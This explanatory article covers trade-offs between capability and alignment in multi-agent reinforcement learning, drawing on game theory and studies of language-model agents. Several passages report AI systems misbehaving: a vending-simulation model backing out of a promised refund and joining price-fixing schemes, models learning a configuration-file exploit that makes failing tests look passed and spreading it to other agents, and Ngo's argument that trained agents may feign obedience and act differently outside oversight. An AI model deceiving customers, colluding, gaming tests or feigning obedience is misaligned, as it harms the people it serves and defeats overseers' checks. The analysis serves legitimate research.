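# Trade-offs between capability and alignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

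## What multi-agent training is, and what a trade-off would mean

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more AI agents act in a shared environment, and the training procedure updates at least one of them using the resulting rewards. Researchers developed it on games, robotics and traffic control, and now also apply it to language models that write or program together. The rewards that make such agents better at their task may also make them less honest, less obedient or more harmful to others, which people often describe as a trade-off between capability and alignment. Capability means how well agents do the task their designers score them on. Alignment means how far agents do what the people they act for intend, follow stated rules such as honesty, and avoid harming others.

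### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent chooses an action in each situation using a rule called a policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is a reply. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm has the agent try many actions, without showing it the right one, and makes those followed by high reward more likely next time. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, so a chess program can learn to give up a piece now for a win forty moves later.

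The reward that designers choose is only a proxy for what they want. An outcome reward depends only on the result. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained largely with outcome rewards. A rule checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran the model's code against tests, and apart from a format check, nothing judged the reasoning. The model became very good at maths but also began mixing English and Chinese. Training for its successor, R1, added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This made the reward process-based, meaning that it depended on how the agent acted as well as on the result.

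Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It is a particular danger when no simple rule can check an answer and a second neural network scores it instead. Guo and colleagues used such a network to score general replies in the last stage of R1's training, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

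Their algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in this case, and the algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the score of answer i, its "advantage", is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the others. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. The formula has no term for why an answer scored well, so if the answers are sales pitches and a dishonest pitch outsells the honest ones, the dishonest pitch gets the positive advantage.

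### Several agents in one environment

In multi-agent training, each agent has a policy and a reward, but the reward depends on what all the agents do. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) writes agent i's reward as a function R_i(s, a₁, …, a_N) of the environment's state and the actions of all N agents. As a result, an action that earns a high reward early in training can earn a low one later because another agent has learned a response to it. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents that learn independently under these conditions have no guarantee of converging.

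Multi-agent settings fall into three kinds, depending on how the agents' rewards relate to each other. In a shared-reward team, every agent receives the same reward, like workers who assemble a machine together and are judged only on whether it runs. In pure competition, the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) gives the example of a sumo match. Mixed-motive settings fall between these two, as when a supplier and a manufacturer both gain from selling a product but still haggle over the margin.

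Mixed motives are the hardest of these to analyse. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for them, notes that a team problem reduces to finding the best joint policy and a zero-sum problem to finding the best defence against the worst opponent, while a mixed problem reduces to neither. The balance between common and opposed interests also varies by degree, and agents can behave in qualitatively different ways as it shifts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) names trust and commitment as difficulties that arise only with mixed motives. A teammate with an identical reward has no reason to break a promise, and a pure opponent has no reason to make one that anybody would believe. Mixed-motive problems also include social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all do so, as when fishing boats overfish a lake.

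Most of the literature uses "cooperative" for teams that share a reward, but *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) calls these teams "collaborative" and uses "cooperative" for agents with mixed motives.

All three labels compare the agents' rewards with one another but not with what people want, so agents whose rewards match perfectly can still do harm. For example, if a programming agent and a reviewing agent both earn a reward whenever code passes review, both do well when the reviewer passes everything. This is collusion, in which agents cooperate against a rule or check that their designers meant them to uphold.

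Self-play trains a model against, or together with, copies of itself. Because the copies keep improving, the model faces increasingly hard challenges that nobody had to design. Researchers call this sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Co-training updates several agents, or several roles of one model, in the same training run. Opponent shaping is a family of learning rules that account for how an agent's actions change what the other agents learn.

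Liu and colleagues give a simple example of co-training, in which two small language models write a Python program together without communicating. One writes a helper function, and the other writes the main function that should call it. They receive a joint reward, which rises with valid structure, valid syntax, tests passed and proper use of the helper. Their extension of GRPO samples a group of joint attempts, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and gives both models the same resulting advantage. This leaves the problem of credit assignment, which is to decide which action by which agent earned the reward. If the main function passes its tests because it contains a backup for a broken helper, the update reinforces the broken helper too. In the same way, it would reward a truthful agent for a deceitful partner's success.

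### What "alignment" can mean

In its most familiar sense, alignment means following the intent of a principal, the person or body for whom the agent acts. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws on the economics of delegation and attributes misalignment to a difference between the agent's objective and the principal's true one, or to one of them having information that the other lacks. The principal, in this account, can be a user, a designer, a company or someone the system merely affects. Whether a system counts as aligned therefore depends a good deal on which of these is chosen.

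Following rules, such as being honest, is different from doing what the owner wants. An agent can be honest against its owner's wishes, or lie because its owner told it to. Alignment can also mean avoiding harm to third parties or to the group as a whole. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects to the usual focus on one agent and one person because that focus ignores harm to everyone else. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) likewise argues that agents should be aligned with social norms and users' well-being, as well as with the intentions of users and developers.

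A sales agent shows how these come apart. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which several language models each ran a snack business, under the instruction to maximise the bank balance at the end of one simulated year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired chocolate bar, Claude agreed and then backed out. It did what the owner had asked, misled a buyer, and left that buyer out of pocket. (One may doubt that a real owner would want this. Intent is wider than the literal instruction, which is one reason why even the first sense is hard to measure.)

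Honesty and the welfare of others can also conflict. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a later version of the simulation, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices with rival sellers, then broke 11 truces. Keeping such a truce is honest, but it means overcharging customers, who pay less if a seller lies to its rivals and undercuts them. Under an alignment score that counted only broken promises, a seller that kept to the price-fixing agreement would still rank highest.

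Carichon and colleagues use disaster relief to make a similar point. After an earthquake, agents for a charity, two governments and a haulage firm must deliver medical aid. The charity wants aid to go where need is greatest, the governments want their own citizens served first, and the firm wants low costs. Each agent could serve its principal faithfully, and the group could carry out an agreed plan, while the people in most need went without. Carichon and colleagues count agreement among the agents' objectives as a separate form of alignment. It seems better to treat it as part of capability, since it helps agents finish the task and colluding agents' objectives also agree.

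### Three claims under one name

"There is a trade-off" can stand for at least three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The *drift claim* is that reward rises and alignment falls during one training run. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a case in which language models optimised to win customers in a simulated market gained 6.3% in sales, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

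The *tax claim* is that, given equal training, adding an alignment objective lowers the task score. A clean way to test this is to train the same model twice, with and without the extra objective. Guo and colleagues did this for their language-consistency reward and found that it slightly lowered performance. Much of the literature on the "alignment tax" or "safety tax" uses a looser measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The tax therefore includes everything lost during the extra stage, including any forgetting that further training on some other narrow subject would also have caused.

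The *restriction claim* is that leaving out a kind of training avoids a harm but loses a capability. R1's 400 steps are a single-agent example, since stopping early limited reward hacking but gave up whatever a longer run would have taught. With several agents, the question is whether a developer who avoids training them against one another also gives up skills that such contests build. An experimenter can see this loss only by also training a model without the restriction, because the loss consists of what the restricted model never learned.

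### Two points and a frontier

The drift claim is the easiest to demonstrate and the easiest to read too much into. For example, a model might start a run with scores of 50 for capability and 90 for alignment, and end with 70 and 75. This would show that alignment fell as capability rose under one training method, but not that the gain required the loss, because another method might have raised capability to 70 and kept alignment at 90.

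The relevant boundary is the Pareto frontier, the set of points from which no available method can improve one measure without worsening the other. If an available method can reach C, then B is not on the frontier, and a developer who stopped at B gave up alignment unnecessarily. A single method that reaches C is enough to refute the trade-off between A and B. Repeated runs that end at B can't prove the trade-off, though a wide search that fails to find C would make it more likely, and an argument from incentives might explain the failure.

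Guo and colleagues published scores for successive stages of their model, which show how capability and alignment can change during training. AIME and CNMO are mathematics competitions. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, which is a narrow part of following a principal's intent.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
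| R1 Dev1 (first intermediate version) | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 (final) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

Between the first two rows, instruction-following rises 25 points and AIME falls 19, which alone would suggest a trade-off, but the final model beats both earlier ones on both measures. Guo and colleagues attribute the AIME drop to the small set of examples used at that stage. The final model, R1, went through several more stages, so the models aren't compared at equal training. It is also still 9 points below R1-Zero on CNMO, so whether a trade-off has vanished can depend on which capability is measured.

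Other single-agent work also suggests a trade-off, but differs on how large it is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" brings, and cites an experiment in which better safety came with larger losses elsewhere. "Inevitably" is too strong, since *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports better safety than existing methods on seven benchmarks with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, did worse on some public tests after that training, and that its developers reduced the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the training.

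Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues that speed conflicts with avoiding collisions in a moving robot, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness tend to rise together in a language model. Its method won 80.7% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.1% on harmlessness, compared with 72.5% and 60.7% for PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The gains over the strongest rival method were much smaller, at 1.3 and 5.6 percentage points.

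Common algorithms may also stop short of the frontier. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the most reward a model could gain for a given amount of change from its starting point. On summarisation and safety tasks, generating several replies and keeping the best-scoring one came close to that limit, while GRPO and PPO both fell short. This result compares reward with distance from the original model, so it does not measure lost capability directly, but it does mean that a disappointing GRPO run is poor evidence that better results are impossible.

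All these cases have a single learner. With several learners, each one's frontier depends on what the others do. An honest seller may lose no sales if its rivals are honest, but most of its customers if they lie. A developer who can change only its own agent may therefore face a real trade-off that would disappear if every seller's training changed together.

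## Theory: why training agents together can set reward against alignment

### Selfish learning in a social dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of a social dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the reward of the agent that chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
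| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average, while defecting earns 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Choosing to cooperate instead of defecting therefore changes an agent's own reward by

$$3q - (1 + 4q) = -1 - q$$

Cooperating earns an agent 1 to 2 points less than defecting, whatever the other agent does. A learner that adjusts its probability of cooperating to raise its reward will therefore keep lowering that probability. The other learner does the same, so its probability of cooperating, q, also falls, which narrows the gap from 2 points towards 1 but never closes it. Two agents that begin by cooperating end up defecting, and each one's reward falls from 3 to 1.

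*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) proves that if both players in a two-player, two-action game follow the gradient of their expected payoff, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to those of one. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

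Whether this looks like a trade-off depends on the partner in the test. Against a partner that still cooperates, a trained defector scores 5, up from 3 before training, so it appears more capable and less considerate. Two trained defectors score only 1 each, so capability and group welfare both fall. Cooperation is also not always good for people outside the game, as the price-fixing truces in the vending simulation showed.

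The derivation assumes that each agent's reward is its own payoff alone, that each takes the other's behaviour as given, and that a choice now has no effect on later rounds. Repetition removes the last assumption. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that one agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for ever. The partner can earn 3 in every round by cooperating, or 5 once and 1 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

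$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which works out as δ ≥ 1/2. A known last round undoes this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains. Rational players will defect in the final round because nothing follows it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. (People don't behave this way. In long games of fixed length they play much as they do when the end is unknown, except in the last few rounds.)

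Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. According to the folk theorem, a game repeated long enough has equilibria with almost any payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria, and we can't tell from the theorem which one a pair of learners will reach.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies that question in a slightly different game, where cooperating lowers an agent's reward by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount b. Each agent is described by the probability that it cooperates after its partner has cooperated and the probability that it cooperates after its partner has defected. If the first probability exceeds the second by r, each extra act of cooperation towards that agent loses c and brings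 back b × r on average. Cooperating therefore raises an agent's own reward only if its partner's r exceeds c/b. In a game played once, the partner has no chance to respond, so r is effectively zero.

They then simulated 2,500 agents, with c/b set at one half. Each agent repeatedly adjusted its two probabilities to raise its average payoff against all the others. When every agent learned at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied widely, it approached "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Early on, both fast and slow learners became less forgiving. But when forgiveness reached its minimum, the slow learners still returned cooperation at a high rate, so the other agents could raise their payoffs by cooperating.

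Copies of one model trained with one learning rate resemble the population that failed. Real training is noisy, though, and in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations a little random noise also brought a uniform population close to generous tit-for-tat. An isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. The simulated strategies consist of two numbers and are far simpler than a language model, so predicting either outcome for real systems from this work would be rash. The work does suggest that training details with no obvious bearing on ethics can affect whether agents end up cooperating or defecting. Experiments with trained agents in such dilemmas are needed to measure how often they drift toward defection in practice.

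Agents could also escape the dilemma by reading one another's programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes programs by the philosopher Peter Danielson that cooperate with their own copies and defect against programs that always defect. This works only if each program can predict what the other will do, and two programs that each wait for that prediction before acting may never act.

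### Competition before a judge who can be misled

Sellers, candidates and bidders compete to be chosen by people who often can't check their claims. In a constructed example, two agents pitch similar products to a buyer, and an embellished pitch beats an honest one 56% of the time. When both pitches are of the same kind, each wins half the time.

| Chance of winning | Rival is honest | Rival embellishes |
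|---|---|---|
| Honest pitch | 50% | 44% |
| Embellished pitch | 56% | 50% |

Embellishing adds 6 percentage points in both columns. Nobody would notice that edge in ten sales, where luck alone typically moves the win rate by about 16 points. Over ten thousand sales, luck moves it by only about half a point, so a training run of that size will reinforce embellishing. Once both agents embellish, each wins 50%, just as when both were honest.

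When the agent is trained against an honest rival, its win rate rises from 50% to 56%, but all the added sales come from that rival. Once the rival has had the same training, the gain disappears and every buyer hears an embellished pitch. A higher win rate therefore shows an increase in capability only relative to a particular opponent.

This is harder to escape than the prisoner's dilemma, where two defectors earn less than two cooperators and so would both gain by cooperating. Here, only the buyers lose when both sellers embellish, because the sellers earn the same as if they had both been honest. Repetition and reciprocity therefore give the sellers no reason to return to honesty, unless embellishing also hurts them, for example through refunds or lost time.

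The same structure appears in methods for training language models on human preferences. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that treat this training as a contest between two policies. Each policy writes a reply, and a model of human preferences gives the probability that people would prefer each reply to the other. The two probabilities add up to 1. At equilibrium, a policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any alternative and exactly half against itself. Cai and colleagues call this policy aligned because no rival can beat it on average.

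They measure a policy's distance from equilibrium by the "duality gap", which is the best score any rival can get against the policy minus the lowest score a rival can hold the policy to. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from a reference model, the honest policy in the example of the two pitches has a gap of 0.12, because it can lose to an embellisher by 56 to 44. The embellishing policy never does worse than a tie, so its gap is 0 and it counts as perfectly aligned. The mathematics is sound, but "aligned" here means preferred by the judge, so an aligned policy is honest only if the judge prefers honest replies.

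The outcome in the example therefore depends on which pitch has the 6-point edge. If a rival could expose an embellishment and the honest pitch then won 56% of the time, the same training would push both agents towards honesty. This is the hope behind AI safety via debate, a proposal to have two AI systems argue before a human judge. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, quote the proposal's premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

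Collina and colleagues also prove that competition can help a user even when every competitor has the wrong goals. In their model, providers commit to rules for how their AI systems converse, and a user who knows those rules consults the systems before making a decision. The main condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own:

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

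Here u is the user's benefit from action a when the true state of the world is y, Uᵢ is provider i's benefit, the weights wᵢ are nonnegative, and c is a constant. If this condition holds for every action and state, and a perfectly aligned adviser could have led the user to the best action, then the user also finds that action in every equilibrium among the misaligned advisers. In a second version, the user tests all the systems and then picks the best one. This guarantees a nearly optimal result without further assumptions about how the information is distributed.

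Their example is a doctor who consults systems built by rival drug companies. Each system favours good treatment but gets a bonus when the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. If every treatment is one of the companies' drugs, the average bonus is the same whichever the doctor chooses, so the average of the systems' goals depends only on the quality of treatment. But if the best treatment is sometimes no drug, then with two companies the average goal favours either drug over no drug by half a bonus. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the competitors share, and competing sellers usually all want the customer to buy something.

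The user in this model also knows far more than an ordinary customer, because she can work out what each system's rule will do for her. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different goals, but needs stronger conditions if providers must offer everyone the same system. These theorems show that competition does not have to worsen alignment, but they describe equilibria among providers who choose their systems strategically, so they do not establish that reinforcement learning would reach one.

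### Many agents under one flawed reward

Agents need not compete for a flawed reward to cause trouble. Suppose that automated tests decide whether a program passes, that the tests have a loophole, and that each agent finds it with probability 0.001. The chance that at least one of a thousand independent agents finds it is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

One agent making one attempt would have had a 0.1% chance. But one agent making a thousand independent attempts would have the same 63% chance as a thousand agents making one attempt each, so the increase comes from the number of attempts rather than the number of agents. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so a thousand of them may amount to far fewer than a thousand separate searches.

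Communication makes the multi-agent case different. If the thousand agents can't communicate, the expected number that use the loophole is one. If they can, and everyone copies whatever works, there is a 63% chance that all thousand use it. This raises the expected number to about 632, although no agent has become better at finding loopholes.

With a single agent, reward hacking spreads through training because the algorithm reinforces exploits that increase reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use software tools, finds substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero than in the related model DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning. With several agents, an exploit can also pass from one to another in a message or a shared file, even to an agent that isn't being trained.

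Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that reward hacking can spread from one model to another. They first taught small open models facts about a testing environment, then trained them with GRPO to pass its tests. The models learned exploits such as a configuration file that makes failing tests appear to have passed. Other models without this training then received a hacking model's passing solutions as references for new tasks. After seeing ten such solutions from one source, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in only 0.4%.

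Hu and colleagues also derive when a rare hack will spread. Suppose a small share x of the solutions in circulation are hacks and each agent sees k of them. The chance that one of the k is a hack is about kx. An agent that sees one hack goes on to produce a hack itself with probability θ₁, so new hacks appear at a rate of about kxθ₁. Honest passing solutions appear at a rate u₀, the agent's success rate when it has seen no hacks. The share of hacks is therefore multiplied at each step by approximately

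$$R = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

A rare hack spreads when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. For example, suppose each agent sees five solutions and copies a lone hack 5% of the time. If agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, R is 0.31 and the hack dies out. If the tasks are so hard that agents honestly solve only 20%, R is 1.25 and the hack spreads.

Greater capability can raise or lower R. A better programmer is better able to reproduce the hack, which raises θ₁, but also adds more honest solutions to the shared pool, which raises u₀. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks hacking persisted in several chains of agents after the original source had left. In one set of chains, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more as the chain went on, and the code comments justifying the exploit became more persuasive.

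The formula assumes that agents draw their references at random, that their habits stay fixed, and that no agent discovers the hack on its own. Hu and colleagues trained the hacking model by itself and did not update the models that copied it. Their results therefore support the claim that exploits spread between agents, but don't show that training agents together produces more of them. Joint training would plausibly increase the spread, because each agent that copied an exploit would also earn reward for it, and the next update would raise θ₁.

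This mechanism fails when honest work is plentiful or when somebody inspects the work before the other agents see it. If a reviewer lets through one fifth of hacks and nine tenths of honest solutions, then by the same reasoning R is multiplied by 0.2/0.9 and falls from 1.25 to 0.28. In the experiments, however, even the reviewers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Having a thousand agents also gives more chances for one of them to report the loophole. But if the reward counts only passed tests, an agent earns nothing by reporting it and may lose an easy source of reward.

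### Motives learned from long competition

The arguments so far concern what agents do to earn a given reward. In the 2020 essay *Multi-agent safety*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks what agents might come to want during training. He starts from the premise that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities across many kinds of task) would need a very rich series of training tasks, which may be too hard to design by hand. An autocurriculum among many agents in a large simulated world could supply these tasks, much as competition and cooperation among early humans helped to produce human intelligence.

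In a hypothetical environment, agents earn reward for gathering virtual food. To get more than their rivals, they might learn to communicate, form coalitions or work out the physics of their world. Their designers want those skills and don't care about the food. The reward exists only to keep the competition going, so it gives them little control over which motives develop with the skills.

Ngo expects the motives that helped in almost every situation to become the most firmly established, probably including gathering resources and building coalitions. Suppose a developer takes an agent with a strong drive to gather resources and briefly trains it to run a company, a job in which it should not hoard resources for itself. The agent could lose the drive, or it could keep it and learn that feigning obedience will bring more resources later. In either case it would look like a good chief executive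 during training. Ngo thinks the agent is more likely to feign obedience, because that takes only one additional inference, whereas losing the drive means removing something that a very long period of training repeatedly reinforced.

If Ngo is right, the restriction claim holds, because the competition that builds general skills also builds the dangerous motives. His argument is about how training gives agents goals. It differs from the well-known claim that an agent with almost any goal will find resources useful, which assumes the agent already has goals.

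His main suggestion is to reward obedience to human instructions throughout the long competitive phase, rather than only at the end. One commenter objects that this could fail for the reason Ngo gives in the chief executive case. Agents that already seek resources and their own survival could learn that following instructions serves both, and never come to value obedience for its own sake. Another commenter adds that an agent might obey inside the simulation because it would be killed for disobeying, then stop once it is outside and no longer under threat.

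Ngo replies to the first objection by arguing that timing should matter. Training for the chief executive's job might start when 99% of training is over, and obedience training when only 20% is. Obedience training can also use instructions that oppose whatever the agents already want, which is much harder to arrange within a real job. He concedes that the worry remains. His reply weakens the objection, since a motive with less training behind it should be easier to displace, but doesn't answer it. A resource-seeking agent that expects punishment for disobedience will follow even an instruction to give its resources away, so the reward still cannot separate the two motives.

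The step about "one additional inference" is also open to doubt. Gradient-based training changes whichever parts of the network most readily improve the reward, not whichever require the fewest inferences, and nobody knows in general whether that favours a new motive or a new reason for acting on an old one. In introducing *Shaping safer goals*, the series that includes this essay, Ngo calls the techniques he proposes speculative.

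Language models fit the argument less well than the agents Ngo imagines, because they spend most of their training learning to predict human text and are trained by reward, with or without other agents, only later. If late training rarely changes core motives, as he supposes, a short period of competition at the end should leave whatever motives the models learned from text largely intact. Human text contains much ambition, bargaining and betrayal, but learning to predict such behaviour is different from earning reward for it. Ngo thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came closer than any other AI system of the time to his picture of long general training followed by brief specialisation, though he was unsure whether it was useful to speak of its "motivations" at all.

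The rise in deceptive marketing in El and Zou's experiment suggests that late training can still change behaviour considerably, which is evidence against the idea that early training fixes an agent's character. Later training might therefore also reverse the change, unless the model only learned when to hide the behaviour. Ngo's argument would apply more strongly to a language model if competition made up a large, early part of its training, so that the model acquired its general abilities from competing instead of from text.

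### When theory predicts no conflict

One way to remove the conflict is to give every agent the same reward and make that reward measure what the principal wants. In the prisoner's dilemma, let each agent receive the sum of both payoffs. Mutual cooperation then earns 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 5 + q and defecting earns 2 + 3q, so the effect of cooperating changes from −1 − q to

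$$(5 + q) - (2 + 3q) = 3 - 2q$$

This is positive for every possible q, so the same selfish learning rule now leads to cooperation.

Sharing the reward is not enough to align the agents. The programmer and reviewer, for example, both gain from lax review. The two sellers' win rates always add up to 100%, so a shared reward based on total sales would be the same whether they were honest or embellished. The reward has to depend on what happens to the buyer. Even a team with a perfect shared reward may do badly if it settles into a poor way of working together that no member can improve by changing alone. That is a failure of capability, and theory does not predict that making the team better at its task would make it less aligned.

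The other way is to leave the rewards selfish and add checks so that misconduct lowers an agent's expected reward. Suppose a monitor catches a defector with probability d and imposes a fine F. Defecting gains at most 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation is the better choice whenever d × F exceeds 2. If the monitor catches half of all defections, the fine must exceed 4. For the sellers, suppose a check disqualifies a share d of embellished pitches and gives the sale to an honest rival. A seller that embellishes against an honest rival then wins 0.56(1 − d) of the time, which is below 50% once d exceeds about 11%. At that rate, honesty is also the better choice against a rival that embellishes. A check can therefore miss most embellished pitches and still remove the incentive to embellish, if the advantage from cheating is small and the penalty is large.

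These calculations treat d as fixed, but agents in training may learn which misconduct the monitor misses, which would lower d. If the monitor is also a learning agent, it needs an incentive to keep checking, since feedback based only on outcomes can reward it for approving work unchecked. Neither condition resolves Ngo's worry. An agent that obeys only to earn reward gets the same reward as one that values obedience, so both conditions predict good behaviour only while the reward or the check remains in place.

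## Experiments in social dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects in a single move, so it never has to learn how to do either well. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built simple video games in which cooperation and defection are strategies carried out over many moves, which agents have to learn. Two agents learned each game at the same time. Each used its own small neural network to estimate the future reward of every possible move, and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

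In Gathering, an agent earns one point for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a delay. It can also fire a beam that removes its rival for a while after two hits. Hitting the rival earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. They hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

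Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. If network size is a rough stand-in for capability, greater capability can increase or reduce cooperation, depending on the game. Agents that cared more about the future defected more in both games, although the theory of repeated games predicts that such agents find cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, the likely reason is that removing a rival benefits an agent only later.

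### Language models trained on their own points

Leibo and colleagues' agents started with no knowledge, whereas language models have already learned from human text and instructions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested recent frontier models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and reports a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of initial bias persists under reinforcement learning.

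The experiments used open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights about 0.1% of the model's size. The same adapter played both sides of every ten-round game, a setup called self-play.

The algorithm was a version of GRPO. It played groups of K games from the same random seed, so that differences in score came from the agents' choices and not from the luck of the deal. The advantage of an action in round t of game i was

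$$A_t^{(i)} = G_t^{(i)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} G_t^{(j)}$$

Here G is the agent's own points, excluding the partner's, from round t to the end of the game, with later rounds counting slightly less. Because G includes later rounds, retaliation would reduce the value of a greedy move, but the partner must first have learned to retaliate.

The first of the three games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the theory section. The prompt called the moves A and B and did not name the game, which made it harder for the models to rely on discussions of it in their training data.

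In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each agent values each type of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both can see all the values. They request quantities at the same time, and if the requests for a type of item exceed the supply, the game divides it in proportion to the requests. Suppose one agent values only books at 10 and the other values only hats at 10. If each takes all of its favourite item and they split the balls equally, both earn 105 points. If both request everything, each gets half of everything and earns 60.

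Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Each agent holds a rock, paper or scissors hand. Ten coins are worth 10 points each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Neither can see the other's hand, so each sends one message before requesting coins. The game reveals the hands and requests after each round. The pair earns most if both tell the truth and the agent with the winning hand takes all the coins, while the other waits for its turn.

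The table shows one agent's points per round. Piche and colleagues specified the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The other figures follow from the rules. Those for Split No-Comm are based on the hats-and-books example, and those for Trust-and-Split are averages over winning and losing hands.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy against a cooperator | Cooperator against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
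| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 105 | 60 | 111.7 | 53.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

All the model families converged to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with rewards above the greedy level and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than the greedy level, then fell back to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to the greedy level.

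In Split No-Comm, agents learned to request the maximum of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then asked for all the coins. This honesty is weak evidence of alignment, because lying gains an agent nothing when its partner will ask for everything regardless of the message.

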